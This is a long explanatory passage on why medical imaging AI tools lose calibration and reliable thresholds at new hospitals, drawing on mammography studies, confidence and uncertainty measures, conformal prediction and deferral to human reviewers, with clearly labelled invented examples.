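In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 800 have an average predicted probability of a nodule of 5%, and 6% of them show one. The other 200 have an average of 50%, but only 26% show a nodule. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. An ECE of this size can look tolerable even though the gap is 24 points for the scans that the tool rates as suspicious.

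The ECE can also jump when the probabilities barely change, one of the flaws listed in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024). Suppose half the patients in a sample are ill and a tool gives every patient a 50% probability of illness, so its ECE is zero. If it instead gives the ill patients 50.1% and the healthy ones 49.9%, and the ECE groups predictions above and below 50% separately, the ECE rises to almost 50 percentage points. A hospital should therefore ask for the gap between the predicted and actual rates of illness in each group, as well as the average gap.

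A model can rank cases moderately well on new data and still have a large expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested its model unchanged on 614 images from another collection, where the AUC was 0.787 and the ECE was 19 percentage points.

### The Scottish mammograms

A decision threshold did not carry over to breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers in Aberdeen ran 55,916 past screening examinations, from April 2016 to March 2019, through Mia, a commercial AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia gives each set of mammograms (breast X-rays) a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is at or above the preset threshold of 0.1117.

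Mia ranked the examinations very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled. Its sensitivity there was 97.3% and its specificity 52.7%. Of the 26,671 women it would have recalled, 438 (1.6%) had a cancer that screening had detected.

Knowing who manufactured the machines was not enough to predict the problem. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all the Scottish machines. However, nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic model used in Scotland, the Selenia Dimensions. Earlier work had covered an older model, the Lorad Selenia.

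Kheiron needed data from Scotland to reset the threshold. The researchers supplied 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 with a negative result confirmed by a later screening, and 8,000 with an unconfirmed negative result. Kheiron first proposed a single new threshold of 0.2938.

With that threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five mammography machines, at a different date on each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, according to the image headers. Mia had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old machine software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one. The first human reader's recall rate did not jump similarly.

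Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. It needed images of 35 more cancers because the first set contained too few cancers from after the upgrade. The researchers tested the new thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them.

| Scottish test set | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
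| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have made about 16,000 fewer recalls but missed 21 more of the 303 cancers. It would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and its higher sensitivity could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Some of the extra recalls would have been useful, because they included 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds, after the service had cleared them.

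The Scottish result comes from one product and one screening centre. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that cites this result, concludes that a screening programme buys a particular version of an AI system, calibrated for particular hardware, and that both the version and the hardware change during a contract.

### Thresholds at other sites

Google's breast screening AI also recalled too many women when two London screening services tried it, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI read current mammograms without influencing anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using older data, mostly from 2016. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on the older data and in live use, but it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3%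 at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. One service met this target (6.7% against 4.7%), but the other did not (10.0% against 4.7%). The researchers did not yet know which women had cancer, so they had to rely on recall rates, which cannot show whether the extra recalls are false alarms.

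Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of patients and human readers who had become less likely to recall women. Their older data support the first. Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on the Lorad Selenia, the same two models as in the Scottish case. The same change of machine may therefore have caused problems for two companies' products.

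In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product from iCAD on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in one Swiss screening programme. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the threshold at which sensitivity plus specificity was highest, first for all the machines together and then for each type.

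| Machine | Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity, shared → own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 90.5% → 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% → 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% | 65.7% → 77.1% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% overall and slightly increased the number of cancers found. But on the Philips machine, the AI still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists missed 2. Resetting a threshold cannot correct poor ranking, and Blum and colleagues advise programmes to consider not using the AI on such a machine. The evidence against the Philips machine rests on only 35 cancers. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which tends to make results look better than they are.

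The product's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists at first knew how much the scores differed. If the tool's instructions for use list B's scanners, B's managers will know that the maker permits this use, but not whether a threshold of 0.40 suits those scanners.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a hospital uses a threshold set on images from a different manufacturer's machine. The study tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. It set each threshold on one manufacturer's images so that the AI would detect as many cancers as the radiologists had, then applied that threshold to the other manufacturer's images.

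| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | GE | −13.1% to −32.5% | −39.2% to −78.2% |
| GE | Philips | +10.6% to +33.4% | +62.9% to +442% |

The ranges show the smallest and largest changes among the three systems. At worst, the false positive rate became more than five times as high. Patients at the different sites were similar in age and breast density, so the machines are the most likely cause. A mismatch in patients had a smaller effect, with the false positive rate rising by 95% to 160% when the researchers set the thresholds using younger women with cancer and older healthy women.

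All three systems in Sweden performed better on Philips images than on GE images, but in Switzerland the problem occurred on the Philips machine. The Swedish systems also performed differently in two regions that both used GE equipment. A list of manufacturers is therefore a poor guide to where a threshold will work, and a hospital also needs to know the model and software version.

Most of this evidence comes from mammography, where large screening programmes can compare the AI with known outcomes, and lung CT may behave differently.

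### Correcting for prevalence

Even if the new site's images are just like the original site's, a difference in disease prevalence changes the predictive values. For a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, the positive predictive value is 50% at a prevalence of 10% but only about 8% at a prevalence of 1%.

If the tool's scores are calibrated probabilities, a hospital can correct them for a new prevalence. The calculation uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

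new odds = old odds × [new prevalence ÷ (1 − new prevalence)] ÷ [old prevalence ÷ (1 − old prevalence)]

Suppose the hypothetical tool gives a scan a 40% chance of showing a nodule. Its odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. At hospital A, where 10% of scans show a nodule, the prevalence odds are about 0.11. If hospital B's prevalence is 20%, its prevalence odds are 0.25, or 2.25 times as high. The corrected odds at B are 0.67 × 2.25 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. If B wants to flag every scan with at least a 40% chance of a nodule, as A does, its threshold on the uncorrected score should be about 0.23.

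The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is how many times as common a given score is in scans with a nodule as in scans without one. At hospital A, that ratio is 6 for a score of 0.40. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the correction by assuming that the ratio is the same at both hospitals and only the prevalence differs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that a hospital does not need a new model in that case. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) makes the same assumption and offers a correction that needs only an estimate of the new prevalence.

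Acquisition shift can change the likelihood ratio. Suppose B's prevalence is 10%, the same as A's, but grain from the sharp kernel makes a score of 0.40 three times as common in scans without a nodule. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the true chance of a nodule at that score falls from 40% to 18%. The formula would still give 40%, because the prevalence has not changed. If B's staff wrongly concluded from the extra flags that nodules were twice as common, the formula would give 60%, more than three times the true figure.

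The mistake also happens with real images. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained small networks to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes in breast cancer slides. They used slides from two scanners for training and slides from the third for testing, rotating through all three. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but one network classified only 21% as dividing. Standard methods that estimate prevalence from the scores gave 4% to 9%, because they treated the scanner's effect on the scores as a change in how common dividing cells were.

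Correcting for these prevalence estimates gave worse results than leaving the threshold alone. Averaged over the three scanners, the network's F1 (macro-F1 for a single type of cell) was 0.725 with its original threshold and between 0.52 and 0.55 after the corrections. Resetting the threshold with expert labels from the new scanner raised F1 to 0.762. But a threshold chosen from the labels of a single image gave only 0.646, so resetting it with too little data can also lower performance.

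B should therefore estimate its prevalence from expert readings of its own scans. It should use the formula only if those scans pass a separate check for acquisition shift.

### Whether to recalibrate at once

When a tool's probabilities are wrong at a new hospital, the standard advice, which Swaminathan and colleagues criticise, is to recalibrate it with small corrections where possible. For example, refitting the intercept adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). This keeps patients in the same order of risk, needs far less data than a new model and immediately gives patients at that hospital more accurate probabilities.

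However, the data used for recalibration must come from the new site. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) recalibrated models for pneumonia in children by temperature scaling, which adjusts one number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It fitted this number on validation data, then tested the models on a separate dataset with a different makeup. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 17.2 to 16.9 percentage points, and it got worse in 9 of 26 runs.

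Swaminathan and colleagues raise a different objection. They criticise "reflexive recalibration", in which researchers adjust a model without asking why it was wrong. In their main example, a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery is miscalibrated at a second hospital because the pathologists there examine tumours differently. If the second hospital's method is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original at most other hospitals. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first hospital's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at the second hospital too.

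A model can misestimate risk at a new site for unexpected reasons. A prostate cancer model underestimated risk for patients in Europe and North America. One likely reason is that its developers used data from a trial that recorded every man's family history, whereas clinics tend to record it only if a relative had an aggressive cancer. The same problem could arise at any hospital that uses ordinary clinical records. Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept. The models had been developed in younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol have a different relationship to dementia.

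Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can run its own study. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

The Scottish case supports their objection. The first new threshold, 0.2938, was chosen before anyone knew why a correction was needed, and it averaged over two software versions that needed very different thresholds. The researchers discovered this only because they tracked the monthly recall rate and then read the image headers. Another hospital with the same machines can now check its software version, although nobody has confirmed that the Scottish thresholds would work elsewhere.

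But hospitals cannot always find the cause. Blum and colleagues suspect that the iCAD product had seen too few images from the Philips machine in training, but they could not rule out differences in image processing or in how staff positioned the patients. Separate thresholds still improved the results. Waiting for a full explanation in London would have left the AI with a recall rate two or three times the human reader's, which would have been hard to justify if the AI had been influencing care.

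Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration would help in several of their own scenarios, and that even a partial understanding of the cause can guide a correction. But they object to recalibrating before looking for the cause, and they are right when a likely cause is easy to check, as software versions and kernels usually are.

Suppose the managers of the invented hospital B, where the tool flags 340 of 1,000 scans instead of 270, raise the threshold to 0.60 to reduce their radiologists' workload before finding out why the tool flags more scans. If the cause is that nodules are twice as common at B, the tool will flag only 216 scans but miss 48 nodules instead of 20. If the cause is image noise from the sharp kernel, a higher threshold may be reasonable, but it will suit only that kernel. B might do better to run the tool on smoother reconstructions, if hospital A's threshold works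 on them.

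## What a low confidence score does and does not tell

Makers and researchers use the word "confidence" for several different things, so whether low scores reliably mark the scans that the tool misreads depends on what the score measures. If they did, radiologists at the invented hospital B could concentrate on the low-scoring scans and trust the tool on the rest.

### Five signals

| Signal | What it describes | Invented example at B |
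|---|---|---|
| Disease probability | How likely the scan is to show a nodule | 0.05 |
| Probability that the answer is right | How likely the tool's "nodule" or "no nodule" is to be correct | 0.95 for "no nodule" on the same scan |
| Uncertainty | How much doubt remains, because of the image or because of the training | A spot so hazy that experts disagree, or a kernel that was absent from the training scans |
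| Out-of-distribution score | How far the image lies from the training images | Far more grain than in the training scans |
| Image-quality rejection | Whether the software can process the scan at all | Missing slices |

The top two rows are easy to confuse. A radiologist who sees "30%" beside an unflagged scan needs to know whether that is the probability that the scan shows a nodule or the probability that the tool is right. If it is the probability of a nodule and the scores are calibrated, "no nodule" is right for 70% of such scans.

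Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training. More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this distinction is a modelling convention, so the same uncertainty can count as either kind. For example, a small nodule blurred by a 5 mm slice is ambiguous to any software that receives only 5 mm slices, but a 1 mm reconstruction of the same scan may resolve the ambiguity.

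An out-of-distribution score often uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the training average, relative to how much the training images vary. For example, if noise level were the only feature and training scans averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 4, a scan with a noise level of 36 would be four standard deviations from the average.

A classifier can read an unusual scan correctly. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who promise to detect a classifier's errors but test only whether their score detects outliers. A score gets credit on such a test for accepting an ordinary image, even if the classifier gets that image wrong.

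Image-quality rejection gives the radiologist no information about disease. The quality check would stop a scan with missing slices, but it would probably let B's sharp-kernel scans through, because the images themselves have no defects.

### Calculating confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw number for each possible answer. The softmax function converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

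share for an answer = e^(raw output for that answer) ÷ sum of e^(raw output) over all answers

If the raw outputs are 1.2 for "nodule" and 1.0 for "no nodule", the share for "nodule" is 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 2.72) = 0.55. This is the larger share, so it is also the maximum softmax probability. With an operating threshold of 0.5, the maximum softmax probability is the share of the tool's chosen answer. At other thresholds, the two can differ. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, the tool flags a scan that scores 0.45 for "nodule", although "no nodule" has the larger share, 0.55.

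Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

entropy = −sum over answers of (share × log₂ share)

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has the entire softmax share and 1 bit when two answers split it equally. Shares of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.993 bits, which is close to maximum doubt. With only two possible answers, entropy and the maximum softmax probability rank scans from most to least certain in the same order, so displaying both gives the radiologist no extra information.

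Neither formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For that, developers can train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, which together form an ensemble. They then calculate the mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The result is high when each network is sure of its answer but the networks disagree.

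### Two scans that score 0.55

Suppose the invented tool contains four networks and averages their scores. Two of B's scans each score 0.55. One shows a faint nodule and was reconstructed with a kernel found in the networks' training data. The other shows an obvious nodule but was reconstructed with a kernel the networks have never processed.

| Invented scan | Scores of the four networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
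|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint nodule, familiar kernel | 0.50, 0.54, 0.56, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.004 |
| Obvious nodule, unfamiliar kernel | 0.10, 0.25, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.509 | 0.484 |

These cases call for different responses, but a radiologist who sees only the 0.55 cannot tell them apart. All four networks give the faint nodule an ambiguous score, and a radiologist may also find it hard to judge, so the patient may need a second reader or a follow-up scan. A radiologist would easily recognize the obvious nodule, so its score points to a problem with the tool, which a smoother reconstruction might fix for this patient and every later one.

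Mutual information can be low even when the networks disagree, if each network's own confidence is low. Scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.75 also average 0.55 and split the networks two against two, but the mutual information is only 0.07.

Training several networks takes a lot of computing, so some developers obtain several predictions from one. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off random parts of the network each time. Test-time augmentation flips or rotates the image and checks whether the prediction changes.

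### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network can become more confident as images become less like its training data.

These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region and stays there. The raw outputs then change linearly, and the gap between them almost always keeps growing. Raw outputs of 1.2 and 1.0 give a softmax confidence of 0.55 for the higher-scoring class. Outputs of 12 and 10 give 0.88, and outputs of 60 and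 50 give more than 0.9999. Confidence therefore approaches 100% even though the network was not trained on such inputs.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to ensembles, entropy and mutual information. Under mild conditions, all these uncertainty measures level off as one input value grows without limit. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore not guaranteed to flag unfamiliar inputs either.

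The proofs concern inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem by Hein and colleagues does not directly apply to images, as they acknowledge. The change made by B's sharp kernel is also small compared with those in the proofs. The proofs do show that nothing in the design of these networks forces confidence to fall on unfamiliar images. Some other designs do force it, such as radial basis function networks, which compare each input with stored reference points and produce almost equal shares far from the training data.

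A change of scanner can also leave the confidence score unchanged because the score responds only to certain combinations of the network's internal features. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this as a structural blind spot of the maximum softmax probability, which barely changes when an image's features change in any other direction. This might explain why the measured diameters changed but the detector's confidence did not when Soliman compared a soft and a sharp kernel, although nobody has tested that explanation.

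Shin and Kim's remedy checks whether the part of the features that the score ignores is typical of the predicted class. It matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift, but they tested it on general image collections, not medical scans.

### Silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong output that carries high confidence, so nothing prompts a review. A shift in scores alone can cause one. Suppose a nodule would score 0.42 on A's scanner, just above the threshold of 0.40, and B's scanner lowers every score by 0.20. At B the nodule scores 0.22, so the tool does not flag it, and its apparent confidence in "no nodule" is 78%.

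Better calibration does not necessarily make a model's errors easier to detect. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated 10,000 predictions from two models that always gave the same answers. The first model's confidence scores matched its exact chance of being right, while the second's were compressed into the range from 90% to 100%. Their expected calibration errors were 2 and 45 percentage points respectively, but both had an AUC of 0.82 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Detecting errors depends on the order of the scores, and rescaling them only changes where a hospital should set its cut-off.

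Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the more elaborate methods consistently beat the plain softmax score. Their test images were broadly similar to the training images, so the study did not establish how the scores would perform at a new hospital.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested confidence scores under several kinds of shift, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate AURC, researchers discard the least confident answers one at a time, record the error rate among the rest at each step, and average these error rates. A lower AURC is better. The table gives the results for the softmax score.

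| AURC of the softmax score (%) | No shift | Artificially degraded images | Acquisition shift | Manifestation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Skin photographs | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69 | 8.18 | not tested | 12.1 |

None of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. The best overall added Monte Carlo dropout to the softmax score, but it reduced the chest X-ray figure under acquisition shift only from 23.1 to 22.1. Results from one clinic also did not predict results at another. One method was the best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital.

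AURC rises when the classifier makes more mistakes, even if the confidence score separates right from wrong answers as well as before, so the rise in AURC from 15.3 to 23.1 does not show that confidence became less informative. To imitate acquisition shift in chest X-rays, the researchers held out a whole public dataset, so the patients and labelling methods changed along with the machines.

### What newer studies add

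The 2023 benchmark is dated and used even older networks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria separated the two effects that the AURC combines. They trained two networks, including a newer transformer design, on NIH chest X-rays. They then tested both at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists had labelled the images.

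The confidence score was the distance between the network's output and its operating threshold. For the older network, this score separated correct flags from false alarms with an AUC of 0.646 on NIH images, 0.607 at Stanford and 0.685 in Hanoi. It was therefore a modest guide to errors on the NIH images and remained one at the new hospitals. The NIH figure may be somewhat too low, because software extracted those labels from written reports and some apparent false alarms were probably real findings.

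The confidence score is only a modest guide, but it still has some use. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the older network's flags were false alarms, compared with 42.1% of the half with higher confidence scores. A radiologist who trusted that half would still have been wrong about two times in five.

Many products display a heatmap of the areas that influenced the result, and a radiologist may feel reassured when it highlights a plausible area. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the confidence scores never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For the older network, the relationship between this measure and errors reversed between hospitals, so a check tuned on NIH data made error detection worse in Hanoi.

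In one study of software that outlines structures in images, confidence remained more reliable on new data. For *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (April 2026), Maganti trained a network to trace blood vessels in retinal photographs. On two other datasets, its overlap with experts' outlines fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUC for using uncertainty to find wrong pixels barely changed, from 0.850 to 0.846 on one dataset and 0.835 on the other.

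Maganti concludes that the warning signal is most reliable on unfamiliar images, but another experiment in the same paper contradicts this. Mild artificial noise and blur reduced the AUC for finding errors from 0.765 to 0.648, and the overlap from 0.76 to 0.52. The home test set also contained only 20 images. The paper gives two different values, 0.722 and 0.838, for the same dropout method with the same number of runs, so small differences between its figures mean little. The noise result is more relevant to hospital B's low-dose scans, though grain in a CT scan differs from noise added to a photograph. Maganti also stresses that no rule based on uncertainty can catch an error the network makes confidently, such as labelling a vessel as background.

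Ensembles seem to warn of failure more reliably than single networks. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which disagreement between the outlines drawn by several networks was the most reliable sign of failure, and describes entropy and test-time augmentation as less reliable when scans differ from the training data. Its own method takes less computation because it uses only one network. It replaces the style features of a new scan with those of training scans and measures how much the tumour outline changes. This method and entropy caught different failures, and combining them worked best. Training the network to be insensitive to such style changes weakened the warning without improving the outlines.

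Distance from known images can help as well. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance between a new outline and a set of checked examples. On prostate and hippocampus MRI from several sites, this was competitive with ensemble disagreement. The study ranked cases within each site, a stricter test than pooling them, because in pooled data a score could look good merely by separating scans from the site with the most failures from the rest.

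### When a model states its own confidence

Vision-language models take an image and a question and produce a text answer. They can also output a numerical confidence score, which is convenient because the hospital doesn't need access to the model's internal calculations.

In November 2026, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (*Answer or Defer?*, 2026) asked eight models with downloadable weights to judge whether single slices of brain MRI showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The images were 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers.

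The researchers tried every possible cut-off on stated confidence after seeing the results, which favours the models. On the glioma patients, no cut-off kept errors among the accepted answers to 5% or less for any model. With an error limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B had 24.4% of its slices accepted, and every other model had at most 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, which its developers had trained further on medical data, reported an average confidence of 95% while missing more than half of the abnormal slices. Confidence hardly changed with the size of the abnormality, even though the models missed small ones far more often.

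To explain this, the researchers split the covariance between confidence and correctness, a measure of whether the two rise together:

covariance = (share of "yes" answers) × (share of "no" answers) × (average confidence in "yes" − average confidence in "no") × (accuracy of "yes" − accuracy of "no") + differences within each answer

The long product depends only on which answer the model gives. The remainder is positive if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers of the same kind. Confidence gives a useful warning only if the remainder is positive, and for Gemma-4-12B it was almost zero. The model's average confidence was 0.969 for correct "yes" answers and 0.970 for wrong ones. For "no" answers, it was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong.

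The model was more confident when it answered "yes", so its confidence mostly reflected which answer it had given. Among the glioma patients, 83% of its "yes" answers were right but fewer than half of its "no" answers were, so higher confidence went with correctness. Among the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. The correlation had opposite signs in the two groups for all eight models. For two of them, accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence kept more slices within a 20% error limit than any confidence cut-off did.

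These models are small by current standards, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Detailed averages were available for only four of them. The reversal does not isolate the effect of scanners, because the patients and healthy volunteers differed in health as well as in the machines used, and software had removed the skull only from the patients' images. The failure at the 5% limit does not depend on this comparison, because it comes from the glioma patients alone. It remained when the researchers retested four models using only large abnormalities and slices well away from any abnormality.

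### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the truth:

probability that the true answer is in the set ≥ 1 − α

The hospital chooses α, the error rate it will tolerate. For α = 10%, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Staff take scans with known answers, such as A's 1,000 panel-read scans, and record the softmax share that the tool gave to the true answer on each.
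2. They find the value that just over 90% of these shares reach. Suppose it is 0.30.
3. For each new scan, the software includes every answer with a share of at least 0.30.

A scan that scores 0.85 for "nodule" gets a set containing only that answer, because the other answer scores just 0.15. A scan that scores 0.55 gets a set containing both answers, which amounts to "don't know".

The guarantee holds for any model, however poor. But it requires the old and new scans to be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, there would be no statistical way to tell which were which. B's sharp kernel and lower dose would break this assumption, and so would a difference in prevalence.

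Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested this on tissue slides from five clinics. The guarantee held for slides from the three clinics used to train the networks but failed for slides from the other two. It also failed when the researchers changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue. Recalculating the cut-off with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

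*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which used patient records rather than images, shows how far the guarantee can fail. The sets from its kidney disease models should have contained the truth for 90% of patients, but on a different dataset they did so for only 22–25%. Two of the models nearly always gave a single answer, which suggested high confidence, but they were wrong for about three patients in four.

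*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used COVID-19 data, found that the share of prediction sets containing the correct answer ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks. Standard tests detected shift in every task, so they could not show which guarantees had failed.

A weighted version of the method gives more influence to old cases that resemble the new ones. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends it for brain imaging across different scanners. But weighting works only if some old cases resemble the new ones, and A has no sharp-kernel scans.

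Even with local data, the guarantee may be of little use for a yes-or-no question. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a hospital could meet a 90% target with 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong ones and 10% "don't know", or with 90% "don't know" and 10% wrong answers. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it can hold overall while failing for a rare disease. In their skin images, the sets contained the correct diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

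### Low and high confidence at an untested site

Suppose B runs the tool on its first 200 scans and many results have low confidence. Some of those results will be right, but B has a good reason to stop and look for a cause, starting with the kernel. Checking a false alarm would take its staff a few hours.

High confidence at B is only weak evidence that the tool is safe there, although low confidence is evidence of trouble. B would see high confidence in nearly all the results if the tool worked well, but also if the sharp kernel distorted the nodules' measured sizes without affecting confidence, or if lower scores turned borderline nodules into confident negatives. At A, a panel has checked the tool's answers on 1,000 scans, so the hospital can find out how often the tool's confident answers are right. Nobody has done this at B.

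## When a low-confidence result should go to a human reviewer

A hospital that doubts a result can withhold it and give the case to a human reader. This is deferral, and the idea is older than modern AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) traces it to Chow's work of 1970 on classifiers that may refuse to answer. The argument for deferring low-confidence results has four premises:

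1. Low-confidence results are wrong more often than the rest.
2. A human reader does better than the tool on those cases.
3. An uncorrected error costs more than a review.
4. The hospital has enough readers.

All four can hold at the home site and fail at a partner site. At the hypothetical hospitals A and B, a radiologist reads every scan in full regardless of the tool's output, so deferring a scan means hiding the tool's marks and asking a second radiologist to read it too.

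### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases on which the hospital accepts the tool's answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

selective risk = errors among accepted cases ÷ number of accepted cases

Deferring more cases lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if errors are more common among the deferred cases than among the rest. Another hypothetical tool makes 80 errors in 1,000 scans at its home site and 200 in 1,000 at a new site with different scanners. Both sites defer the 200 scans with the lowest confidence.

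| Invented tool | Errors among 200 deferred scans | Errors among 800 accepted scans | Selective risk | Selective risk if staff deferred 200 scans at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home site | 40 | 40 | 5% | 8% |
| New site | 50 | 150 | 19% | 20% |

At the home site, deferral removes half of the errors. At the new site, it works hardly better than choosing scans at random. Coverage is 80% at both sites, so a manager who counted only reviews would see no difference between them.

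### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Low-confidence results are usually wrong more often than others, at least on data like the training data. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) studied 811 patients of a Brazilian cancer institute, all with biopsy results. Their main model misclassified about 94 of them. When the researchers deferred the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, about 34% of the deferred predictions were wrong, compared with 9% of the accepted ones. But because the accepted group was much larger, it still contained 67 of the 94 errors.

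Nazarov and colleagues also set a confidence cut-off using separate patients and then applied it unchanged. The model deferred 76 patients, of whom 44 (58%) had cancer, compared with 33% of all patients. Because cancer was more common in the deferred group, review of such cases should not wait until the end of the week. However, the model also called 46 cancers benign among the patients it accepted, and at that cut-off none of those patients would have reached a human reviewer. A stricter cut-off catches more errors but sends more patients to review. In the first test, deferring a fifth of the patients instead of a tenth reduced the errors among accepted patients from 67 to 43.

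A small review queue can have a high error rate and still miss most of the errors. In *SpatialUQ* (2026), referring 4.3% of a set of chest X-rays caught 640 errors and missed 5,759. About 59% of the referred answers were wrong, more than twice the rate in the whole set. *SpatialUQ* advises against relying on its score for small, localised findings such as nodules, or under severe shift, so the score is unsuitable for much of what hospital B needs.

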